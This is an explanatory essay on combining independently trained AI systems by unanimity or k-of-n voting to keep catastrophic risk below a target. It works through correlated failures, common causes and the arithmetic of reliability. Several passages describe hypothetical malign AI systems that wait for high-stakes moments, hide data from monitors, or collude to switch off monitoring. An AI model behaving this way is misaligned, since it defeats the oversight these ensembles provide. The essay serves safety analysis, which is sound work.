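# Combining independently trained AI systems to keep the risk of catastrophic behaviour below a target

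## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

An AI system that makes consequential decisions has some probability, perhaps very small, of doing something catastrophic. One proposal for lowering that probability is to train several systems separately, give them all the same question, and act only if they agree. The idea is older than modern AI. Engineers were working out the mathematics of triplicated hardware in the 1950s, and some aircraft and nuclear plants rely on several versions of the same software, each written by a separate team.

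Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to run its grid. The agent proposes switching commands, and a wrong command could black out a region for weeks. Three other AI systems, each trained by a different developer, review every command along with the state of the grid, and the command goes out only if all three approve it. Suppose also that each system would approve one disastrous command in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve one disastrous command in a billion (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000). If they all make mistakes on exactly the same commands, one in a thousand will still get through, and the second and third systems add no protection. Most of the dispute about the proposal is about where real systems fall between those two figures.

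### Terms

Catastrophic behaviour is any action or output whose harm is too large or too hard to reverse for people to recover from. What counts as catastrophic depends on the use, but some of the theory doesn't require a list of unsafe outputs in advance. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) prove bounds that hold for any set of unsafe outputs.

The per-system failure probability is the chance that one system behaves catastrophically over a stated unit, such as a decision or a year. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each decision, independently of the others, and makes a thousand decisions a day, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year is about 31%. Kalai and colleagues prove bounds for a single prompt, or one request to the models, so anyone who wants a yearly figure has to do this conversion.

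The target level is the highest probability of catastrophe that people will accept for the whole arrangement over a stated period. In a well-known example, civil aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually read as a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, includes this figure.

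An ensemble is a group of AI systems that receive the same task, with a fixed rule for combining their outputs. The grid company uses a unanimity rule, so nothing happens unless every system agrees. Under a majority rule, the ensemble would do whatever more than half of the systems choose.

The failures of two systems, A and B, are independent when learning that one has failed does not change the probability that the other has. In symbols, P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails). Two companies can be independent in the everyday sense, with no contact between them, and still build systems that fail together, for instance because both systems were trained on the same web pages. Such shared data is a common cause, meaning a single factor that makes several systems fail at once.

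A coincident failure happens when two or more systems fail on the same input, whether or not they give the same wrong output. Whether the wrong outputs match makes no difference for the grid company, since there is only one way to approve a bad command. It matters when the systems write programs or draft plans, because two different wrong answers at least show that something is wrong.

### Slips and dispositions

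Suppose two systems each fail on one input in a million. System A fails at random, so it will almost certainly answer correctly if asked the same question again. System B always fails on one unusual kind of input, which makes up a millionth of everything it sees, and never fails on anything else. A test that only counts failures would give both systems the same score. But if each system runs three times on every input and acts only when all three runs agree, A's failure rate drops to one in a million million million, while B's stays at one in a million because all three of its runs fail on the same inputs.

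A's failures are slips, errors that strike at random on a given decision. B has a disposition, a tendency that training fixed in the system and that running it again cannot remove. Some dispositions are mundane, such as a false belief about how a type of transformer behaves. The ones that most worry safety researchers belong to misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. A misaligned system is malign if it would cause a catastrophe given the chance. The risk from slips is naturally measured per decision and accumulates with use, whereas the risk of a malign disposition is measured per training run. If one run in a hundred yields a malign system, the probability of having one is 1% however many decisions it makes.

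Averages can also hide a malign disposition. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, points out in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that a system guaranteed to make errors very rarely could still make one at a very important moment. A malign system may wait for such a moment, whereas an accidental error would coincide with one only by bad luck.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something close to the proportion of slips to dispositions in language models. They asked a fixed model each question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, which recurs on every run, and variance, which changes between runs. On science questions, programming tasks and a set of safety questions, the share of error due to variance rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models erred more consistently on easy questions and, in a noisy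 trend, less consistently on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues take these results as a sign that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

If they are right, that helps an ensemble, but only up to a point. The models they tested date from 2025, and the errors were mostly wrong exam answers and failed software tests, which are far from catastrophic. If nine-tenths of a model's error is variance and the rest is disposition, averaging over any number of reruns removes at most nine-tenths of the error. That is a tenfold improvement, and the target may require a thousandfold one.

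Statisticians more often apply the same decomposition across training runs: they retrain a model many times and count as variance whatever changes from one run to the next. An error that one trained model makes every time may therefore still be due to chance, because another training run might have produced a model without it. This is the argument for training the systems separately. Rerunning a system can change its random slips, while retraining can change its dispositions to the extent that they arose by chance. Neither will remove what the data or the training method produces every time.

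### What "separately trained" can mean

People use the phrase for very different arrangements. The least independent involve no separate training, only several runs or copies of one model. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, an entry in a design catalogue from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends this for AI components. It advises engineers to run identical components, accept a result only when they agree, and have a person review the rest. One of its examples is the pair of chips in Tesla's driving computer. Such a set-up can catch a broken chip or an unlucky sample, but it cannot catch a disposition the model learned in training, because identical copies share all their training.

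A developer can instead repeat the training with another random seed, the number that determines the random elements of the process. In fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, a new seed changes only the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models. Comparisons across seeds are rare for large models because each new seed means paying for the training again.

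Demski describes an ensemble of roughly this grade, the "consensus algorithm". A developer reruns the training 100 times with different starting values and settings, acts only on what all 100 systems agree on, and asks for human feedback otherwise. One safe system among the 100 would be enough to block a catastrophe by refusing to agree. Demski doubts that the runs have independent chances of being safe. Nobody knows whether the training method itself yields safe systems, and because all 100 runs share that method, they may all be bad if it is.

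Changing the data or the architecture (the layout of the network) makes models' errors differ more. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared such changes using 82 image-recognition models. They paired a standard model with others whose training differed from it to varying degrees, and counted the test images that exactly one model of the pair got right. Most comparisons used models of nearly equal accuracy, so that a difference in skill could not explain the result. The count was smallest for a new starting point and rose with new settings, a new architecture, a new training objective and a new dataset, in that order. Combining the standard model (76.5% accurate) with the one whose training differed most (75.5%) gave 83.4% accuracy. The models trained on new datasets often had a new objective as well, so the ranking does not isolate the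 effect of data, and classifying photographs is very different from approving commands. Still, the experiment suggests that new data makes models' errors differ more than a new architecture does.

The last grade is another developer, which in principle changes everything at once but in practice changes less. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write the same program many times, varying the underlying model, the programming language and the harness (the software through which a model uses tools and edits files). The models came from several companies, yet the paper lists shared training text and overlapping model lineages among the things that could make the programs fail alike. A company that buys from three suppliers may not know how much training data their products have in common.

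### From triplicated hardware to separately written programs

Redundancy began with identical copies. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes err. He proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the majority output. For this to improve reliability, the machines' errors had to be independent, and all the machines had to give the same output when working correctly, which means there had to be one right answer. He also allowed for errors in the voting device, whose error rate sets a minimum for that of the whole machine. The software that counts the grid company's approvals sets a similar minimum.

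Ten years later, *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) applied the scheme to whole computers, with three copies of each module and a circuit that passes on the output that at least two agree on. If a module works with probability R and the copies fail independently, the trio works with probability 3R² − 2R³, which is 0.972 for R = 0.9. In one of the paper's examples, dividing a computer into 60 modules and triplicating each raised its chance of lasting through its task from 37% to 95%, assuming perfect voting circuits. Below R = 0.5 the trio does worse than a single module, but this threshold is specific to majority voting. If approval instead requires every system to agree, adding a system can never raise the chance of a wrong approval, though it can raise the number of wrong refusals.

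Von Neumann dealt mainly with temporary errors caused by noise, and Lyons and Vanderkulk with components that fail permanently. Both kinds of fault tend to affect one copy at a time, but a design mistake affects every copy, so three copies of a wrongly designed adding circuit will give the same wrong sum. Software does not wear out, and nearly all its faults are design faults, so three copies of one program are hardly better than one.

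Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. As Ron and colleagues recount, N separate teams write a program from the same requirements document, all N versions run on every input, and the output is chosen by majority vote or another consensus rule. Avizienis later showed that the probability of a wrong majority falls exponentially as N grows, provided that each version seldom fails and the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence condition in 1986 and found that it did not hold. *NV-DNN* (2019) applied the method to neural networks, on the hypothesis that separately trained models would seldom err together. The parallel with software is close because a trained model's dispositions correspond to a program's design faults.

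AI safety researchers have since adapted redundancy to systems that might be malign. In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed taking three agents from a training process that usually produces good ones. The agents confer, each suggests an action, and an approval vote decides among the suggestions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that copies a demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the demonstrator assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the learner hands the decision back to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. The method of Kalai and colleagues favours outputs to which enough of several generative models give similar probability, and abstains (gives no output) when it finds no such agreement.

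A shared advantage of these schemes is that nobody has to certify any particular system as safe. It is enough that some of the systems are safe, even if nobody knows which, and Kalai and colleagues think this may be a more realistic hope.

### Ensembles and layers of safeguards

Developers more commonly protect a single AI system with several different kinds of safeguard, which engineers call defence in depth. A filter blocks dangerous requests, a monitor checks the outputs, the surrounding software withholds certain permissions, and a person approves the most serious steps. Each layer does a different job, whereas the members of an ensemble all do the same one. The grid company uses both approaches, since its three judges form an ensemble that serves as one layer around the agent that proposes the commands.

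Layers of safeguards, like ensembles, reduce risk by multiplying small probabilities of failure, and a common cause of failure can undermine both. Unlike an ensemble, a monitor has to recognise a bad output, which Kalai and colleagues stress is sometimes provably impossible. For example, a model can hide a credit card number in a picture of a horse so well that no inspection of the picture will find it. Comparing models can expose the trick, because the picture is far more probable under the model that hid the number than under the others. But the comparison fails if all the models have the same disposition to hide things. A limit on permissions would still work then, because it does not depend on any model's judgement.

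## The gain when systems fail independently

Suppose each of n systems would approve a given catastrophic command with probability p, and their failures are independent. Under a unanimity rule, the ensemble fails with probability pⁿ. With three systems and p = 0.01, that is one in a million. If the systems are not equally good, the probability is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Adding even a poor system helps, since one that independently approves half of all catastrophic commands halves the risk.

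Under a majority rule with three systems, a catastrophe requires at least two failures. Exactly two systems can fail in three ways (A and B, A and C, or B and C), each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. The total is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.01, this is about 3 in 10,000, roughly 300 times the figure under unanimity. A bad judge also does more damage under majority rule than under unanimity. If one of the three approves catastrophic commands at random with probability 1/2, the trio fails with probability exactly p, the same as one ordinary system alone.

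Both rules are special cases of a rule that lets an action go ahead if at least k of n systems approve it. The probability that exactly i systems fail is C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i systems out of n. The ensemble's failure probability is the sum of these terms from i = k to i = n. Setting k = n leaves only the term pⁿ. Bien (1969), in *Tables of Component Reliability for Binomial Redundancy Applications*, tabulated solutions of this sum for NASA, giving the reliability each part needs for a device to reach a chosen reliability. For a device to work 99% of the time, each part must work about 95% of the time if any eight of its ten parts are enough, and 99.9% of the time if all ten are needed.

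The gain is largest when the individual systems are good. Under unanimity, three systems with p = 0.01 are 10,000 times safer than one, while three systems with p = 0.5 are only four times safer. Lyons and Vanderkulk drew the same lesson for hardware, and recommended using redundancy to supplement reliable parts and simple designs rather than replace them.

### Safety against usefulness

A system can also fail by refusing a command that was perfectly good. Suppose each system does this 1% of the time, again independently. Under unanimity one refusal is enough to block the command, and the chance that at least one of three systems refuses is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Requiring agreement has made catastrophic approvals 10,000 times rarer and mistaken refusals three times more common. The same sum gives both error rates for other rules, if each system makes each kind of mistake 1% of the time:

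| Approvals required | Catastrophic action goes ahead | Good action blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 of 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 1 million | 3 in 100 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 5 in 100 |

For a fixed number of systems, a stricter rule increases safety but reduces usefulness. Adding systems can improve both. Requiring four approvals out of five, rather than three out of three, makes catastrophic approvals about 20 times rarer and mistaken refusals about 30 times rarer. This supports tolerating one dissenter in a larger ensemble, at least where failures are accidental, but the argument is weaker where the dissenter might be the only system that isn't malign.

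Designers of emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants also have to choose how many sensors must agree before the plant stops. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, calculates how this choice affects the rate of false shutdowns. If any one of three sensors can stop the plant, which corresponds to requiring unanimity to carry on, false shutdowns happen three times as often as with a single sensor. If each sensor raises a false alarm once in ten years, that means a false shutdown about once every three years. If two alarms are necessary and a sensor takes three days to repair, Ye's formula gives one false shutdown in about 2,000 years, ignoring anything that could set off several sensors at once.

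False shutdowns cost money, and Ye also considers them dangerous. Operators who no longer trust a safety system may bypass it, and each restart is another chance for human error. For the grid company, a 3% refusal rate on a thousand good commands a day would mean 30 refusals for somebody to review. That person would soon learn that refusals are nearly always wrong, and might then override a correct one.

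Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested how well the k-of-n formula predicts the behaviour of language models. In their method, one model writes an answer, several copies of a model act as checkers and vote on it, and the first model tries again if too few approve. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to stick to its solution of a maths problem while the user insisted on a wrong one. Its final answer was wrong 62% of the time. Each checker approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. With six checkers, the formula predicted that 15.5% of accepted answers would be wrong, and the measured figure was 15.6%.

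The prediction was less accurate in their other experiment, where a customer-service bot had to keep a password from an attacker. The formula predicted leaks in 2.2% of the accepted replies, but the experiment produced 3.2%. Some leaks were harder to spot than others, so the checkers tended to miss the same ones. The resulting error matters little at failure rates of a few per cent but grows when the formula is extrapolated to much lower rates. Using the simple formula, Watts and Sokol estimate that the bot could reach a failure rate of one in a trillion at 41 times the cost of running it unchecked. An estimate that allows for the uneven difficulty of the leaks puts the cost at about 160 times.

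### From a lifetime target to a single decision

People usually care about the risk over a whole deployment, whereas the formulas above give the risk per decision. If each decision carries an independent risk q, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N decisions is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, which is approximately N × q when that product is small. So if the grid company will accept a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 and expects a million decisions, it needs q to be about 1 in 10 billion.

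No one could realistically show by observation that a single system fails at most once in 10 billion decisions. Under a unanimity rule, three independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 decisions would all fail together with probability 10⁻¹², a hundred times below the target. Each system could fail as often as once in about 2,150 decisions and the trio would still meet the target. Under a majority rule, each would have to be about 80 times more reliable than that, failing no more than once in 173,000 decisions.

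These figures assume that every decision could cause a catastrophe, which is pessimistic for a company whose systems only review commands. If only one command in a thousand would be catastrophic when carried out, a million commands test the judges about a thousand times. The judges' combined chance of failure per test can then be as high as 10⁻⁷, and three judges that each fail once in 200 tests nearly meet that limit. This looser limit does not apply if an attacker can choose the commands.

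Even if a system used alone rarely behaves harmfully, it is likely to do so at least once over enough answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small safety-trained models. One of them, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

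A small test can therefore miss a behaviour that is nearly certain to appear in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) were able to forecast such behaviours for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, by extrapolating from the queries most likely to produce them.

Requiring repeated runs to agree can keep random errors rare even over a very long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, with 20 disks. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils it. They posed each move as a separate question and sampled answers until one led every other by three votes, and the system made no mistakes. If a single answer is wrong one time in a thousand, the chance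 that a wrong move is the first to gain a lead of k votes is about (1/1,000)^k. Over the whole solution, a lead of two would leave about one wrong move, while a lead of three cuts the chance of any wrong move to about one in a thousand.

Because each extra vote divides the error by a thousand, the vote lead that Meyerson and colleagues need grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A longer deployment therefore needs only a slightly larger ensemble, which is the strongest point in favour of redundancy. But this result depends on the errors being random. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full experiment, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these coincidences by discarding unusually long or badly formatted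 answers, which they took as signs that the model had become confused. Their experiment used a puzzle with known rules, so it could not test what happens when models pursue the wrong goal.

### Why dispositions need their own calculation

Treating each decision as an independent chance of failure gives the wrong answer for dispositions, because training fixes them once for the whole deployment. Suppose one training run in a hundred yields a malign system, and a malign system meets an opportunity for catastrophe about once in 10,000 decisions and takes it. Averaged over training runs, the risk per decision is one in a million. For a deployment of a million decisions, the formula for slips would give a 63% chance of catastrophe. The real chance is about 1%, the chance that the training run yielded a malign system, since such a system would almost certainly attack at some point and any other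 system never would.

For a single system, the conversion exaggerates the risk, but for an ensemble it can understate the risk by a huge factor. With three such systems under a unanimity rule, cubing the average risk of one in a million gives 10⁻¹⁸ per decision, or 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) over a million decisions. But the chance that all three training runs went wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million, and three malign systems may well recognise the same opportunity. If they do, the lifetime risk is one in a million, which is a million times the result of the per-decision calculation. Independent training makes it unlikely that all three systems are malign, but it doesn't make malign systems act at different times.

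A designer therefore has to calculate two risks, one from slips over all the decisions and one from dispositions over the whole ensemble, and fit both within the target. With a lifetime target of 1 in 10,000, three systems keep the second risk within the target only if each training run has less than about a 4.6% chance of producing a malign system. If the chance is 10%, the risk that all three are malign is 1 in 1,000. Using the ensemble for half as long would hardly reduce the risk of catastrophe, because three malign systems would probably still find an opportunity to cause one.

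### How many systems, if one benign member is enough

Under unanimity, one benign (non-malign) member is enough for a veto, so a developer must train enough systems to be confident that at least one is benign. If each training run independently produces a benign system with probability b, then n runs produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski estimates that if a training method yields a safe system 10% of the time, requiring consensus costs around ten times as much as using one system, and that a method that works 0.01% of the time would need an ensemble of about 10,000 systems. These rough figures are too low for a demanding target. At 10%, ten training runs give a 65% chance of at least one safe system. A 99% chance takes 44 runs, and reducing the chance of having none to 1 in 10,000 takes 88. At 0.01%, 10,000 runs give a 63% chance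 of at least one safe system, and a 99% chance takes about 46,000.

Demski is right about the proportions, since the number of runs needed rises roughly in line with 1/b. If nine runs in ten were benign, four runs would reduce the chance of having no benign member to 1 in 10,000, whereas a method that works one time in ten needs 88. An ensemble is therefore a more practical way to improve a training method that usually works than to rescue one that usually doesn't. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which Demski doubts.

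A single benign member with a veto also offers less protection than it might seem to, because benign systems make mistakes. If the other 43 systems in an ensemble of 44 are malign and approve a catastrophic plan, only the benign system can block it, and it may fail to do so perhaps 1 time in 10,000. The joint failure probability of 10⁻¹² worked out earlier requires three benign members. If each system has a 10% chance of being benign, a developer would have to train 81 to be 99% sure of getting at least three.

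Such an ensemble might not get much done. If each of 44 systems mistakenly refused 1% of good actions, together they would block 36% of them. On average, about 40 of the 44 would be malign, and any of them could also refuse good actions for its own reasons.

### Failing together and failing identically

The calculations so far assume that a catastrophe follows whenever every system fails. This overstates the risk for systems that each write their own plan and act only if the plans match, because a catastrophe then requires them all to fail in the same way.

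Suppose three systems each fail independently with probability 0.01, and a failing system picks at random from 100 equally likely bad plans. The chance that all three fail is one in a million, and the chance that they all fail and pick the same plan is 100 × 100 times smaller, or one in ten billion. The reduction is smaller under a majority rule. The chance that at least two systems fail is about 3 in 10,000, and the chance that at least two propose the same bad plan is about 3 in a million.

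Malign systems with different aims obstruct each other in a similar way. One might aim to move the company's money and another to copy itself onto outside computers. Each scheme would need the other system's approval, and a system has no reason to approve a scheme that doesn't serve its own aims. Three malign systems could therefore run in the same ensemble for years without causing a catastrophe. To cause one, they would need a way to bargain or a single act that served all of them, such as switching off the company's monitoring.

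Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, based a proposal on the idea that different AI variants tend to make different errors. In *Running many AI variants to find correct goal generalization*, someone wants an AI to clear the bowling balls out of a room and tells it to remove all spherical objects. Four slightly different variants of the AI each suggest a plan. Two would remove only the balls, one would also remove the lamps, and one would also remove any human heads. The right plan is the only one suggested more than once. Turchin calls it the Schelling point, a term from game theory for the option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Calculators are a simpler example, since working ones all show the same answer and broken ones mostly show different answers.

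The outcome in this example also depends heavily on what the systems have to agree on. Only two of the four plans match, so requiring either a majority or unanimity on whole plans would leave the room as it was. Turchin in effect picks the most common plan, which protects against scattered mistakes but would fail if two variants made the same mistake. Requiring unanimity on each object separately works much better. All four plans remove the balls, but only one removes the lamps and only one removes the heads, so only the balls would be removed.

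Turchin also raises the main objection, which is that variants can naturally converge on some wrong generalisations too. The bowling-ball example arguably contains one. A spherical lamp is a spherical object, so the variant that removes it has followed the instruction literally. Four variants that all read instructions literally would agree on removing the lamps because of that shared habit, so their agreement would not be evidence of what the speaker wanted.

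The gain from scattering shrinks quickly when some bad plans are more likely than others. If half of all failures lead to one tempting bad plan, the chance that three failing systems all choose it is one in eight, rather than one in 10,000. The ensemble in the earlier calculation would then agree on a bad plan about once in eight million decisions instead of once in ten billion.

Turchin suggests varying the starting weights or the inputs, for instance by giving different variants different wordings of the same request. If the answers form two clusters, the instruction was probably ambiguous, and its author can ask the variants why they differ. This should help with mistakes that depend on a particular word. But two of Turchin's rewordings ask for "round" and "circular" objects, and a literal reader would still take the lamps. Only the third, which asks for sports equipment, excludes them.

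## How correlation limits the gain

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), which came from work for NASA on software for uses such as flight control, gave the standard explanation of why separately developed systems fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

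### Uneven difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee imagine all the programs that different teams might write for the same task. On any input x, some proportion of those programs would fail. Later writers call this proportion the difficulty function, θ(x). For AI systems, θ(x) is the probability that one more run of a training process would produce a system that fails on x.

The model rests on two assumptions: each version is an independent random draw from the population of possible programs, and inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. On a given input, two versions then both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall probability is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. By the definition of variance,

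P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and p = E[θ] is the per-system failure probability. Independence would give p² alone. The variance is the extra risk, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%. This happens because the coins share the same conditions, even though neither coin affects the other.

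The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose 1% of the grid company's commands are hard to judge, perhaps because they involve an unusual configuration of the network. Each system fails on a hard command with probability 0.1 and never fails on the others, so p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two systems both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million we would expect if failures were independent. Each further system has a 10% chance of failing on a hard command, so it reduces the risk by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. Reducing the risk to one in a billion takes seven systems, whereas three would be enough if failures were independent.

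Eckhardt and Lee's own example has a smoother spread of difficulty. About 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, the hardest inputs cause a tenth of all programs to fail, and the average program fails twice in 10,000 uses. Under a majority rule, five versions would bring the failure probability below one in a billion if failures were independent, but under the model it takes 17. Five versions still fail about a hundred times less often than one. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the distribution because they had almost no data on real programs, so the example illustrates how large the error from assuming independence can be, but not how large it usually is.

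A low failure rate does not imply that systems fail independently. Systems that each failed on every input with probability 0.3 would be unreliable, but their failures would be independent. If most inputs cause no version to fail and a few cause some versions to fail, the inputs must vary in difficulty, so the failures cannot be independent. Well-trained AI systems are likely to fail in this pattern. For example, Ron and colleagues traced many coincident failures in AI-written programs to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

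On an input that more than half of all possible programs get wrong, a majority vote does worse than a single program, just as it does with unreliable hardware modules. Under a unanimity rule, adding systems helps except on inputs where every system the training process could produce would fail.

The model's assumption of a random draw fits retraining an AI system with a new seed better than it fitted human programmers. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate θ for a new software project, because that would take many separately written programs. A developer of small AI models can estimate θ by running the training many times and counting the failures on each input, though this would cost too much for the largest models.

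Another difference is that Eckhardt and Lee treat each program as either always or never failing on a particular input, whereas a language model may fail on one run and succeed on the next. This doesn't matter much, because the formula for two failures keeps the same form in Littlewood's (1996) *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, which allows each component to fail only some of the time under the same conditions.

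The assumption about inputs is harder to defend, because an attacker who can submit commands will look for hard ones. In the example above, all three systems fail together on a random command with probability 1 in 100,000, but on a hard command with probability 1 in 1,000, and the attacker can keep trying. The systems must also not influence one another. A system trained on the outputs of another developer's system may inherit mistakes that an independent training run would have avoided.

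Finally, these results are averages over all the ensembles that a process could produce. One pair of systems might never fail on the same input, while another might share every fault. The average is useful to someone deciding whether to build an ensemble, but someone who has already bought three systems needs to know how often those three fail together. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the joint reliability of a particular pair of programs has to be measured.

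### Different methods

If one population of systems finds the same inputs hard, an obvious response is to draw from different populations. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each development method its own difficulty function. For a system built by method A and another built by method B, the probability that both fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

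The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. A negative covariance means the pair fails together less often than independent systems would.

Suppose methods A and B each find 1% of commands hard, and the systems they produce fail on 10% of those commands and never on others. If both methods find the same commands hard, both systems fail on 1 in 10,000 commands, as before. If one in ten of A's hard commands is also hard for B, both fail on 1 in 100,000. If one in a hundred is, both fail on 1 in a million, the same rate as for independent systems. If there is no overlap, they never fail together.

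Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide a limited number of methods among several versions. Littlewood and colleagues explain that if a catastrophe requires every version to fail, and the methods are otherwise equally good, the best plan is to use all the methods and spread them as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, A, B and C, AABBC is better than AAABC. There is no equally simple rule for majority voting among three versions, where mixing methods can even make the ensemble worse.

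The condition that the methods be equally good matters a great deal. If B fails on 20% of the commands that are hard for A and on 30% of all others, the two difficulty functions are negatively correlated, but both systems in an A–B pair fail on 2 commands in 10,000, twice the rate for a pair of A systems. A weak system chosen only for being different can therefore be a worse second judge than another system trained with the good method.

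It is doubtful that negative covariance ever occurs in practice. Littlewood and colleagues mention one experiment that produced it, but the errors were planted deliberately, and they call the case rather contrived. They think positive covariance is more likely, but that different methods will usually still do better than one method used twice. Their expectation seems right for AI too. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse ensembles shared wrong answers slightly less often than other equally capable ensembles, though the difference was within the margin of error.

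The Littlewood–Miller model suits an ensemble of systems from different developers better than the Eckhardt–Lee model, because the developers use different processes. But to choose the best combination, a buyer would need to know which inputs each developer's systems tend to fail on, and developers seldom know this themselves. Using different suppliers is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't justify multiplying the systems' failure rates.

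### Common causes and the floor on risk

Reliability engineers often use a cruder model. They divide each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose common cause makes every component fail at once. The beta factor, β, is the proportion of a component's failures that have a common cause. Fleming introduced it, and according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) it remains the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems.

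If each of n systems fails with probability p, and the failures without a common cause are independent, the chance that all n fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Adding systems shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005, so no number of systems can bring the risk below 5 in 100,000. Two systems already get within 2% of that floor, so a third reduces the risk by less than 2%, whereas under independence it would reduce it by a factor of a thousand. Redundancy can never reduce the risk from a single system by more than a factor of 1/β, which here is 20.

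This is a serious problem for demanding targets. The grid company needed a joint failure probability of about 1 in 10 billion per decision, and three independent systems that each failed once in 10,000 decisions met that easily. If 5% of their failures have a common cause, the joint failure probability cannot fall below 5 in a million. Over a million decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe would then exceed 99%. These systems could meet the target only if no more than about one in a million of their failures had a common cause.

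The common-cause model is an extreme case of uneven difficulty, in which a few inputs have θ = 1 and every system fails on them. Less extreme unevenness slows the gain from adding systems but doesn't stop it. The table below compares the two cases, with p = 0.001 throughout. The hard-command column repeats the earlier example. The last column assumes that 10% of failures have a common cause, so that two systems fail together about equally often in both columns.

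| Systems that must all fail | Independent | 1% of commands are hard | 10% of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Pairwise tests alone can't show which of the last two columns applies, and for five systems those columns differ by a factor of a thousand. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* makes a similar comparison for groups of 30 components. In its most strongly dependent scenario, the average number of components that failed at the first breakdown ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model, even though the dependence between any two components was the same in every model. A cautious assessor who has only pairwise data should use the common-cause model,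 because the systems can't all fail together more often than any two of them do, and this model comes close to that limit.

Estimates of β vary widely. Littlewood cites a 1981 hardware study with data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives 0.005 to 0.05 as the range IEC 61508 expects for diverse programmable electronics, and derives a β of up to 0.46 for a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families. At 0.46, no ensemble, however large, would be much more than twice as safe as one system.

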